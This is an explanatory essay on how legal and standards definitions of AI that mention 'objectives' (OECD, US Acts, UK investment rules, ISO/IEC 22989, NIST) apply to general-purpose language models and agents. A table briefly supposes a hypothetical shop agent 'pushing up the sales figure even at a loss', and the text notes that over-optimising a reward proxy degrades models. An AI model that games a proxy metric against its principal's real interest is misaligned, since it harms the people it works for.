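# Legal definitions of AI that refer to objectives, and how they fit general-purpose models

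## What a legal definition of AI does, and what "objective" can mean

A law that regulates artificial intelligence (AI) has to define it. Since 2019 many legislators have used some version of a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. It describes AI as a machine-based system that, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. In 2023 the OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the newer phrase, and an American federal statute of 2020 uses the older one.

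The objectives clause of such a definition is the wording that refers to objectives, goals or purposes. The most natural reading is that the system must have a fixed objective, which is a goal that someone chose before the system ran and that stays the same while it runs. A chess program has one. A chatbot that drafts a eulogy in one minute and repairs a spreadsheet in the next does not obviously have one, and neither does a program that breaks an assignment into smaller jobs that it chooses itself. Whether the definition covers those systems depends on what "objective" means, and engineers, lawyers and users mean at least four different things by it.

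### What hangs on the definition

A law's scope is the range of cases it covers. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what the law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and from what date. The definition of AI determines what the law regulates. It also largely determines whom the law binds, since the duties fall on the companies that build, sell or use systems that meet the definition. Hogan Lovells' *What is an AI System?* notes that the AI Act's rules for AI systems do not apply to a system that does not meet the Act's definition.

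A definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that the legislators meant to cover. Schuett ties over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality, under which an EU law may go no further than its aim requires, and under-inclusion to effectiveness. He illustrates both problems with a definition that covers any system able to achieve goals in the world. It includes game-playing programs, which hardly need regulation. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal, even though a regulator would worry about exactly that kind of car.

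Definitions that are too broad or too narrow both cause practical problems. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a task force that New York City set up in 2017 to deal with its automated decision systems. One city agency objected that the task force's definition might cover formulas in a spreadsheet. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force was only trying to work out which systems needed oversight. In Britain in 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, regulators used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and past results. The method used decades-old statistics, which a definition written around modern machine learning would miss, and the dispute over the grades ended with senior officials resigning. No AI statute was involved, so the episode does not prove that any definition failed. It does show that technically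 simple systems can cause harm, which is why O'Shaughnessy favours starting with a broad definition and narrowing it only for good cause. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) objects that recent proposals already cover software that is not AI, and even some work in mathematics, statistics and engineering.

### Statutes, recommendations, standards and guidance

The legal force of a definition depends on the kind of document it appears in. A statute is binding, so a regulator can penalise a company for breaking it, and courts have the final say on what it means. A recommendation, such as the OECD's, records what governments have agreed to aim for, and nobody can enforce it. A technical standard is a specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines AI terms. Companies generally follow standards by choice or because a contract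 requires it. Official guidance explains how a public authority interprets a statute. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and issued in final form on 29 July, explain the AI Act's definition but are not binding.

Voluntary texts can acquire legal force. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments by formal legal status and excludes most voluntary codes, but it includes a code if companies that follow it are formally presumed to comply with binding law.

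Copying is the more common route. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of the official definitions back to the OECD. The OECD expressly declined to say who should be liable for what, and loose wording does little damage in a text that nobody enforces. But once a legislature copies that wording into a statute, judges have to decide cases on it. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for American policymakers, also describe drafters reusing definitions across laws with quite different aims. They add that the stakes rose in 2024, when the US Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. An agency can therefore no longer count on being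 able to fix a vague definition by interpreting it.

### Models, systems and agents

The OECD sentence defines an AI *system*, not an AI *model*. For present-day AI, Sun and colleagues define a model as trained parameters and their architecture. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them, and the architecture specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. A system prompt, the text a company places before every conversation, is therefore part of the system, not the model, though the exact boundary between the two is open to dispute.

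An agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task with limited supervision, choosing intermediate steps and using tools such as a web browser. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The same model, with its parameters unchanged, can be part of a chatbot, an agent, or a program that writes up doctors' notes.

### Four meanings of "objective"

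The *training objective* is the mathematical quantity that training minimises or maximises, such as prediction error. Engineers choose it and write it down exactly.

An *instruction* is the task that a user or operator gives a model while it is in use, usually as a prompt in ordinary language. Several people may give instructions at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes between instructions given by OpenAI, by developers who build on its models, and by users, and sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which apply when they conflict.

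A *learned goal* is an unwritten aim that observers attribute to a trained system because of how it behaves. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes a possible example. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and models that learn from their ratings tend to write at greater length. Someone who saw only the outputs might say that such a model aims at length. This is the least certain of the four notions, because two observers can explain the same behaviour by different goals and no document shows which is right. The developers may not know either. *What is AI?*, an OECD post explaining the 2023 revision, acknowledges that engineers may be unaware of the objectives implicit in their training data.

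In EU product law, a system's *intended purpose* is the use the provider intends it for, which can be found in the provider's documentation and marketing. According to Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the Commission's guidelines treat the intended purpose as external to the system and objectives as internal.

In a simple predictive program, these meanings are close enough that a drafter can write "objectives" without choosing among them, but in language models they diverge.

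### What the training formulas contain

In the longest stage of training, pre-training, a language model works through text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training minimises the next-token loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the text, with the sign reversed. A token that was assigned a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one that was assigned a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over an enormous amount of text.

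A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet-gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

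Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. They first trained the model to imitate answers that hired labelers had written. The labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Finally they adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the reward model. In simplified form, this last step maximises:

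$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The prompt is $x$, the model's answer is $y$, and $r(x,y)$ is the learned reward, averaged over many prompts and answers. The second term penalizes drift between the model in training, $\pi$, and the model as it was before this step, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing the score too strongly can make the model worse by other measures.

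Neither formula contains a term for what a user will later ask the finished model to do. In the next-token loss, $x$ is whatever text the developers collected. In the RLHF expression, the task appears only inside $x$, which changes from one example to the next while the quantity to be maximised stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model for all their prompts. In the comparison data, 45.6 per cent of prompts asked for generated text such as stories, 12.4 per cent were open questions, 11.2 per cent asked for brainstorming, and the rest ranged from chat to summaries. The trained models could also answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although the training data contained very few such requests. A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so nobody needs to compute either formula while it answers.

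The training procedure arguably does have an objective that humans chose, which is to make the model follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues describe their aim in much the same terms and contrast it with next-token prediction. But "follow the user's instructions" has no particular content until a user supplies some, so a regulator cannot use it to determine what the system is for. Newer training methods do not change this. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a larger process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The reward is tied to known problems during training, but the user's later request remains as open as before.

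### Three test systems

Three systems make the differences concrete, and any proposed definition has to cope with all of them.

System A is a credit-scoring classifier. It takes a loan applicant's record and predicts whether the applicant will default, and its developers trained it to minimise prediction error. Such classifiers often use a loss with the same form as the next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. But a bank wants a prediction of default, so here the training objective is nearly the same as the job.

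A is therefore the easy case for an objectives clause, though not for the definition as a whole. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes two credit scorecards built from a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression, an old statistical method that fits weights to a fixed formula. For one card, an algorithm divided incomes and late payments into bands and picked the variables; for the other, people did. The cards separated defaulters from non-defaulters almost equally well, scoring 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet on one reading of the Commission's guidelines, the hand-built card may fall outside the AI Act's definition, while the automated card probably meets it. The Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, so a bank's duties could depend on whether people or an algorithm made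 those choices.

System B is a general-purpose language model that people use through a chat window. Its developers trained it in the two stages above, and it takes on whatever task the user types.

System C is an agent built on a model like B's. A shopkeeper tells it to raise the shop's sales. It decides for itself to rewrite the product pages and change some prices, and it instructs other agents to write advertisements and answer customers.

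| | Training objective | Instruction | Learned goal (illustrative) | Intended purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Credit classifier** | Minimise error in predicting default | None; the applicant's record is data, not a request | None that its behaviour gives reason to attribute | Assessing loan applicants |
| **B. Chat model** | Next-token loss, then learned reward | Whatever the user types | Writing long answers | Open-ended assistance |
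| **C. Shop agent** | As for B; no term for sales | "Raise the shop's sales", plus the orders C writes for other agents | Pushing up the sales figure even at a loss | Running a shop's sales and marketing |

A person gives C its instruction, but C decides what orders to give the advertising agent, and the shopkeeper may never see them. The OECD's post acknowledges that some systems develop sub-objectives and set objectives for other systems, but maintains that objectives can always be traced back to a human. The advertising agent's objective is therefore "human-defined" if the term only requires that the objective can be traced back to a human, but not if it requires that a person chose that particular objective.

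## From the textbook's goal-seeking agent to the OECD definition of 2019

The objectives clause goes back to a university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The book treats AI as the design of agents. It defines an agent as anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so a thermostat qualifies, though most people in the field now use the word more narrowly. The book defines an agent's intelligence by how well the agent does by some standard of success.

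### The rational agent

Whatever an agent senses at a given moment is a percept. The textbook describes an agent's behaviour by an agent function, which, in a line that Sun and colleagues quote, "maps any given percept sequence to an action":

$$f : P^{*} \to A$$

Here $P^{*}$ is the set of all possible histories of percepts and $A$ is the set of available actions. Nothing in this formula is a goal. The goal comes in with the performance measure, a rule for scoring what happens in the environment while the agent acts. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the rule might award one point per minute for each clean square of floor. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, given everything it has perceived so far:

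$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U \mid p_1, \dots, p_t, a\,\big]$$

Here $U$ is the score, $p_1$ to $p_t$ are the percepts so far, and the expectation is taken over whatever the agent cannot know.

The person who designs or assesses the agent chooses the performance measure, and the program need not contain it. A vacuum cleaner that follows one rule, to suck if the floor beneath it is dirty and otherwise move on, can score well although nothing in its code represents a clean room. The textbook uses the term "goal-based" only for agents that store a description of the situation they are meant to bring about. Later summaries tend to lose this distinction. *A.I. go by many names* (2024), for example, describes the book's agents as maximising the value of an outcome "based on a goal function". The legal texts of 2018 and 2019 also lose it, since they mention goals or objectives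 without specifying whether these have to be in the program or only in the mind of the person judging it.

Two AI theorists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, went further and made goals the measure of intelligence itself. In their definition of 2007, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

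The agent is $\pi$, each $\mu$ is an environment that gives rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward there. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more in the sum. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

The reward is part of the environment, so the same agent faces a different goal in each environment and scores well only if it can handle many of them. This fairly describes what people value in a general-purpose chat model such as System B. Drafters of legal definitions kept the word "goals" from this line of thought but dropped the "wide range of environments".

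### The argument among lawyers

Lawyers had good reason to want a definition of this kind. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 2007 that there was no solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on a comparison with humans. People's views of what requires intelligence also change. Computers played passable chess by the 1960s and beat the best human player in 1997, and many people then concluded that chess had not required intelligence. A statute that defined AI by what currently seems intelligent would therefore narrow in scope as computers mastered more tasks.

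In September 2015 Gary Lea, who studied AI regulation at the Australian National University, proposed that lawmakers start from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The World Economic Forum published his article, *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence*, but did not endorse it. Lea reasoned that a regulator's immediate concern is what AI engineers produce and what risks those products carry, so the law should use the word "intelligence" as most engineers do. Lawmakers could then avoid defining consciousness, thought, free will and mind, on which a summit of philosophers had failed to agree the year before. Regulators could also test for intelligence in this sense by specifying an ability and an environment, then measuring the ability in that environment.

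Lea admitted that certification would mean splitting intelligence into separate abilities, such as movement and communication, which fits poorly with a definition built on generality. He did not raise a second difficulty, which is that an official testing whether a system achieves its goals has to know what they are. This is easy for System A, the credit classifier, but for System B the official would first have to pick some goals, and another official might reasonably pick others.

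Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, agreed that goals had become the most common way to define AI but doubted that they would help a regulator. He argued that a goal-based definition replaces one hard-to-define word, "intelligence", with another. In ordinary English a goal is an intention, and two American dictionaries refer readers looking for synonyms of "goal" to the entry for "intention". Whether a machine can intend anything is a metaphysical question that a court would rather not answer. A drafter could avoid the question by defining a goal as any end that someone can state specifically, but then even a simple stamping machine would have the goal of stamping.

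Scherer thought "acting rationally" was no better as a legal test. Chess programs and computer opponents in video games act rationally and endanger nobody, while a program that acts irrationally may be dangerous because nobody can predict what it will do. Schuett makes much the same point with a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians. For his article, Scherer defined AI as machines that can perform tasks that would be said to require intelligence if a human performed them, a definition he called circular. He had found a real weakness, but his own definition brings back the comparison with humans that goals were supposed to remove.

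A drafter can answer the half of his objection about intention fairly easily by writing that people supply the objective, since the machine then needs no intentions of its own. The other half remains, because people also supplied the stamping machine's objective. To exclude that machine, a drafter has to use words outside the objectives clause, such as a list of the kinds of output that count.

Scherer also wrote that a system's initial programming determines its objectives, and that even a system able to alter them would do so according to that programming. This assumption was reasonable in 2016 but holds less well now. A request that a user types into System B is not part of its initial programming, even though training gave the model its tendency to comply.

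### Five alternatives in an American defence act

The US Congress did not choose between goals and comparisons with humans. Section 238(g) of the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, which became law on 13 August 2018, gives five alternatives, and a system needs to meet only one of them:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data;
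2. a system that solves tasks calling for human-like abilities, such as perceiving, planning, communicating or moving about;
3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task;
5. a system "designed to act rationally", including a software agent or robot that "achieves goals" by perceiving, planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, making decisions and acting.

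Only the fifth mentions goals. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, connects it to Russell and Norvig's rational agent, and the wording probably reached the act through a White House report and a 2017 bill. The textbook sorts definitions of AI into four groups: thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally. A White House committee repeated these groups, with a footnote to the textbook, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its examples of systems that act rationally were "intelligent software agents and embodied robots that achieve goals" by the same seven activities, in the same order, as in the defence act. The bill, from December 2017, would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, reprints its five-part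 definition, and the last part is again nearly identical. The evidence for this route is the matching text, not a statement from the act's drafters, but a coincidence seems very unlikely.

The act copied the bill's wording almost exactly, but the bill covered systems that "act rationally", while the act covers systems *designed* to do so. This changes the test from what a system does to what its makers intended. The bill had already dropped the textbook's third group, systems that think rationally.

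The academic literature did not make it necessary to mention goals either. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) printed one scholarly definition for each of the textbook's four groups, and none contains the word "goal". Even the 1993 example of acting rationally refers only to "the automation of intelligent behavior".

The five parts are alternatives, so all three test systems qualify despite doubts about what counts as a goal. System A learns from data, which satisfies the first part. The model in System B also learned from data, and it fits the third part because it is a neural network. System C, the shop agent, meets both of those parts and is the clearest case of the fifth. Having alternatives also makes the definition broad. Dalton thinks the fourth part could take in basic statistical models, and Weaver remarked of the bill's similar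 language that a good lawyer could make it fit a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy.

The definition's breadth did limited harm because section 238 was mainly about how the Pentagon organised and funded its own AI work. Congress also may not have meant the definition to last, since the same section required the Secretary of Defense to produce one by August 2019. In November of that year, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) still reported that the US government had no official definition of AI.

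### One sentence for every system: the EU and OECD drafts

European and international drafters took a greater risk by putting the goal into a single sentence that every AI system has to satisfy. In April 2018 a European Commission policy paper described AI as systems that analyse their environment and take actions, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals". In 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published a longer version, in which AI systems perceive their environment through data, interpret the data, reason about them, and finish by "deciding the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal". This version reproduces almost all of the textbook's rational agent, including the requirement to look for the best action.

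The OECD began its work at about the same time. According to the background note to its Recommendation (OECD, 2024), its committee on digital economy policy agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which grew to more than 50 members. The OECD's list of participants includes officials from the European Commission and the US State and Commerce Departments, and people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. A commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator and a Slovenian AI researcher led the subgroup on what AI is.

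In 2018, according to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, the group described an AI system as having three parts. Sensors collect data from the environment. Operational logic interprets the data "for a given set of objectives" and produces recommendations, predictions or decisions. Actuators then change the environment. The group also used the phrase in its one-sentence definition, under which an AI system influences its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions "for a given set of Objectives".

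Sun and colleagues found this scheme's definition of an AI system almost identical to the textbook's definition of an agent. The term "operational logic", which they rarely found elsewhere, is close to a new name for the agent function. The expert group acknowledges in its paper that it adapted Russell and Norvig's account, and its diagram of an AI system closely resembles the book's diagram of an agent.

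Sun and colleagues based their wider claim, that most official definitions descend from this source, on two searches. They manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, international bodies, standards organisations and campaign groups, concentrating on the EU, the United States and China up to October 2025. They also searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened the resulting 896 papers and kept 37. They then compared wordings and followed citations.

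The evidence is stronger for some links between these definitions than for others. The US standards agency NIST states that it adapted its 2023 definition from the OECD's and from ISO/IEC 22989. The ISO standard also refers to the OECD group's paper, though for its account of an AI system's life cycle. To link the EU's AI Act to the other definitions, Sun and colleagues rely more on shared phrases and supporting documents.

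The textbook's scheme did not fit ordinary software perfectly even in 2019. Sun and colleagues point out that a program that calculates credit scores, such as System A, has no actuator, so it would not be an AI system on a strict reading of the three-part description. The expert group's diagram avoids this problem by allowing the actuator to be a person, which makes the bank clerk who refuses the loan part of the AI system.

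The successive wordings differ in what they require of the goal and in who is supposed to provide it:

| Text | Words about goals | Who provides the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's textbook | Acts for the best expected outcome | The designer or assessor, through the performance measure |
| European Commission, April 2018 | "to achieve specific goals" | Not stated |
| US defence act, August 2018, fifth alternative | "achieves goals" | Not stated |
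| EU expert group, 2019 | "to achieve the given goal" | Not stated; "given" suggests someone outside the system |
| OECD expert group, 2018–2019 | "for a given set of Objectives" | Not stated; "given" suggests the same |
| OECD Recommendation, May 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | People |

The textbook uses a standard of success to distinguish a rational agent from any other. With "for" in place of "to achieve", the OECD group's sentence does not require the system to succeed, or even to choose well. This resolves one of Scherer's complaints, because a car that drives badly is still making decisions for a set of objectives. It also means the reference to objectives excludes little, since practically all software serves some objective. Most of the narrowing comes from the words "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which exclude the stamping machine.

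"Given" is also ambiguous. In everyday English, a given set of objectives is one that someone has already specified, and so is fixed. In mathematics, "for a given $x$" usually means for whatever $x$ you choose, as in the textbook's phrase "any given percept sequence". Under the mathematical reading, an AI system can produce outputs for whatever objectives people supply. System B easily fits this reading, because each user's instruction is an objective. It fits the everyday reading only if "do what the user asks" counts as an objective.

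The drafters probably did not notice the difference between the two readings, because both lead to the same result for a system with only one task. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2018 that all existing AI systems were narrow, meaning they addressed specific problems such as playing games or recognising images.

### "Human-defined"

The OECD's governing council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Under its definition, an AI system is machine-based and "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual surroundings. A second sentence adds that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The expert group had listed the steps by which a system turns perceptions into models and models into options. The Recommendation's definition omits those steps and adds "human-defined".

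It is unclear why the council's text has that word. In its summary of the expert group's paper, the OECD says only that the group's work informed the draft. When the OECD removed the word in 2023, it published a phrase-by-phrase account of the changes, which explains why the word was removed but not why it had been added.

Several motives for including the word "human-defined" are plausible. The Recommendation promotes what it calls a human-centric approach to AI, and the word draws attention to the people behind each system. It also addresses Scherer's worry about intention, though the drafters may not have read him. Or it may simply have described the systems of the time, whose developers chose their objectives.

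The motive for including "human-defined" affects which systems the definition covers. If the phrase was meant as a reminder of who is responsible, or as a description of normal practice, a system that sets some of its own objectives is still an AI system. If it was meant as a condition, such a system falls outside the definition, or at least its maker can argue that it does.

In *Lineage Entries*, Custis, Walker and colleagues raise a case that neither reading clearly settles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, models supervise the training of other models using principles that people wrote. The principles are human-defined, but they are more abstract than objectives. It is debatable whether someone who writes "be honest" has defined an objective for a model that is later asked to plan a wedding.

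If "human-defined" were a condition, the case for calling System C AI would also weaken as the shop agent chose more of its own aims, even though a regulator would have more reason to worry about it. The OECD's members are unlikely to have wanted that perverse result, which is some evidence for the looser reading. But a court applying a statute that copied the phrase would start from the words, and "human-defined" on its face means that humans define the objectives.

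## Objective-based definitions enter American and British law

Congress wrote the OECD's phrase into a statute within two years. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act began as a House bill on 12 March 2020 and became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act. OpenAI began offering developers GPT-3, a language model it had not built for any particular task, in June 2020, after the objectives clause was written but before Congress enacted it.

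GPT-3 resembles System B, the chat model, except that OpenAI had only pre-trained it. To get a translation, a user would type a few English sentences with their French versions, then a new English sentence, and the model would continue the pattern. GPT-3 is a good historical test because it was available while the British government, the international standards bodies and the US standards agency NIST each wrote a definition of AI over the following two and a half years.

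### The American statute

The definition in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) follows the OECD's sentence almost word for word. It covers machine-based systems that "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives", produce predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Congress replaced the OECD's second sentence, about varying levels of autonomy, with one in which AI systems use input from machines and people to perceive environments, to "abstract such perceptions into models" by automated analysis, and to formulate options for information or action. The OECD had dropped much the same steps in 2019.

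System A, the credit classifier, meets this definition fairly easily. The bank set the objective, the output is a prediction of default, and the prediction influences who gets a loan. The hand-built scorecard that Poretschkin describes might not clearly fit the wording about automated analysis, since people chose its variables, but a computer still fitted the weights.

GPT-3 fits the second sentence less well. It is not clear that a program perceives an environment when someone types a paragraph into it. The word "models" is also a problem because, as Sun and colleagues point out, it comes from the idea of representing something in the outside world, and current large language models are not obviously models *of* anything. But Congress may not have meant these steps as conditions. The first sentence uses "means", the usual word for a limiting definition, while the second only describes what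 AI systems do.

Whether GPT-3 met the definition mattered little in 2021. The definition applies to one chapter of the Code, which sets up a research initiative, an office to coordinate it, an advisory committee and a programme of research institutes. Excluding GPT-3 would have affected the scope of federal research programmes but not what OpenAI was allowed to sell.

### A British rule about takeovers

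The British definition affects companies more directly. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government and get clearance before taking a large stake in a company that does certain work in any of seventeen sensitive sectors. A deal completed without that clearance is legally void. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021) describes the sectors. Ministers made these regulations on 10 November 2021, and they came into force on 4 January 2022.

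Schedule 3 of the regulations defines AI as technology "enabling the programming or training" of devices or software for three activities: perceiving their surroundings from data, interpreting data by automated means that are meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and making recommendations, predictions or decisions. The words "with a view to achieving a specific objective" follow this list. The cognitive abilities include reasoning, communication, planning and problem solving, so the definition also includes the comparison with humans that goals were supposed to replace. It covers the technology for making a system, not the system itself.

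Even when a system meets the definition, a deal is notifiable only if the company is researching AI, or developing or producing things that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. System A clearly meets the definition, with default prediction as its specific objective, but its maker probably falls outside the schedule, because forecasting whether an applicant will repay does not identify or track anyone. In practice, the list of purposes narrows the rule more than the phrase "specific objective" does.

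### Two voluntary definitions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Its first example of an output is "content", which is the obvious word for what GPT-3 produces but is missing from the American and British lists. According to a note in the standard, "prediction" can include translating text and creating synthetic images, and need not refer to the future.

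NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The 2020 Act directed NIST to write it, but NIST did not adopt the Act's definition. The framework defines an AI system as one that can generate outputs "for a given set of objectives", without specifying who defines them. The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), still included "human-defined" in August 2022. NIST therefore removed the word during the next five months, well before the OECD did, and does not explain why in the final definition.

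People who commented on NIST's work had noticed that general-purpose models might not fit. The Future of Life Institute, in its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022), expected organisations to use the framework mainly for narrow AI, but urged NIST to cover increasingly general-purpose systems in every part of it. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked for plurals in place of singular phrases such as "intended purpose" and "task", because the singular could suggest that a system has only one intended use. It gave GPT-3 as an example of a model for which that assumption could hide important benefits and risks.

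They objected to the singular, though, not to the idea that people set a system's objectives. In the same letter, they recommended that organisations ask what harmful behaviour a system's objectives could encourage, which assumes that someone has specified those objectives.

| Text | Who sets the objective | Must it exist beforehand? | Must it be specific? | Which outputs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
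| US Act of 2020 | People | Unclear; depends on "given" and "can" | No; a "set" of any size | Predictions, recommendations or decisions only |
| UK regulations, 2021 | Not stated | Unclear; depends on what "with a view to" refers to | Yes | Recommendations, predictions or decisions only |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | People | Unclear; "given", but no "can" | No | Open list: content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions |
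| NIST framework, 2023 | Not stated | Unclear, as in the US Act | No | Open list: predictions, recommendations, decisions |

### The strict reading

On the strict reading, an AI system needs objectives that someone chose before it produced any output. "Given" means that someone has already supplied the objectives, and "set" suggests a list that the person could write down. "Human-defined" means that the list comes from people, and "for" ties the outputs to the objectives on it.

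System A has such a list, with one item. GPT-3 has none, because OpenAI chose no task for it and had not specified the translations or limericks that customers later wanted. GPT-3 therefore falls outside the definition. So does System B, because its developers trained it to follow instructions but left the instructions to the users.

An easy reply to the strict reading is that GPT-3 did have an objective, which was to minimise next-token loss. Engineers chose that objective before training began, so it is human-defined. A defender of the strict reading can answer that GPT-3 does not write a limerick *for* that objective, since no customer wants a low loss for its own sake. The defender can also argue that if training objectives counted, every trained system would automatically satisfy the clause, and courts generally prefer readings that give every phrase in a statute some effect.

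These arguments about the wording are reasonable, but they lead to the strange result that Congress created a national AI initiative covering credit scorecards and excluding the most capable language model of the time. A strict reading would not spare companies a burden either, since the Act mainly organises the government's own work.

The strict reading also fits badly with the rest of the ISO standard. ISO/IEC defines both narrow and general AI as types of AI system. Narrow AI focuses on defined tasks, while general AI handles "a broad range of tasks" well enough. Since both are AI systems, both must have a given set of human-defined objectives. Nobody has a fixed list of tasks for GPT-3, and it would be odd for a standard to require one without mentioning it, even though a broad range of tasks could be a long, fixed list.

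The NIST framework also notes that developers who release pre-trained models may see different risks from the organisations that later deploy those models in a specific use case. It holds both responsible for making the system trustworthy. These statements would make little sense if the framework applied only to models that already had a task.

### The generous reading

The American Act describes a system that *can* make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. On a generous reading, this is a test of ability, so the objectives need not be known when the system is built. GPT-3 would then meet the test, because somebody gives it an objective each time they use it and the model produces output for that objective.

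System B arguably fits these words better than System A does. The loan applicant never gives the classifier an objective, and the bank employee who runs it cannot change its objective by asking. System B's user writes an objective in plain words just before the output appears, and can write a clearer one if the output is wrong. Earlier software served objectives that its developers had anticipated. A model that follows instructions takes objectives directly from the people who have them, so it serves human-defined objectives better than any earlier kind of system.

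GPT-3 is a weaker case than System B because its users often had to convey the task indirectly through examples, and its output might drift from that task. But "can" requires only that the system be able to produce outputs for an objective, even if it doesn't reliably do what the user wanted.

The argument from "can" does not work for the ISO definition, because it describes a system that "generates" outputs. A generous reading of that definition has to rely on "given" meaning "whichever is supplied" and on the standard's treatment of general AI. Of the three definitions, NIST's fits general-purpose models most easily, because it keeps "can" and no longer specifies who defines the objectives.

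The main problem with the generous reading is that the objectives clause then excludes almost nothing, so the definition has to rely on its list of outputs to exclude word processors and other ordinary software. GPT-3 is still hard to fit under the definition, because some of its outputs, such as limericks, are not predictions, recommendations or decisions in ordinary English.

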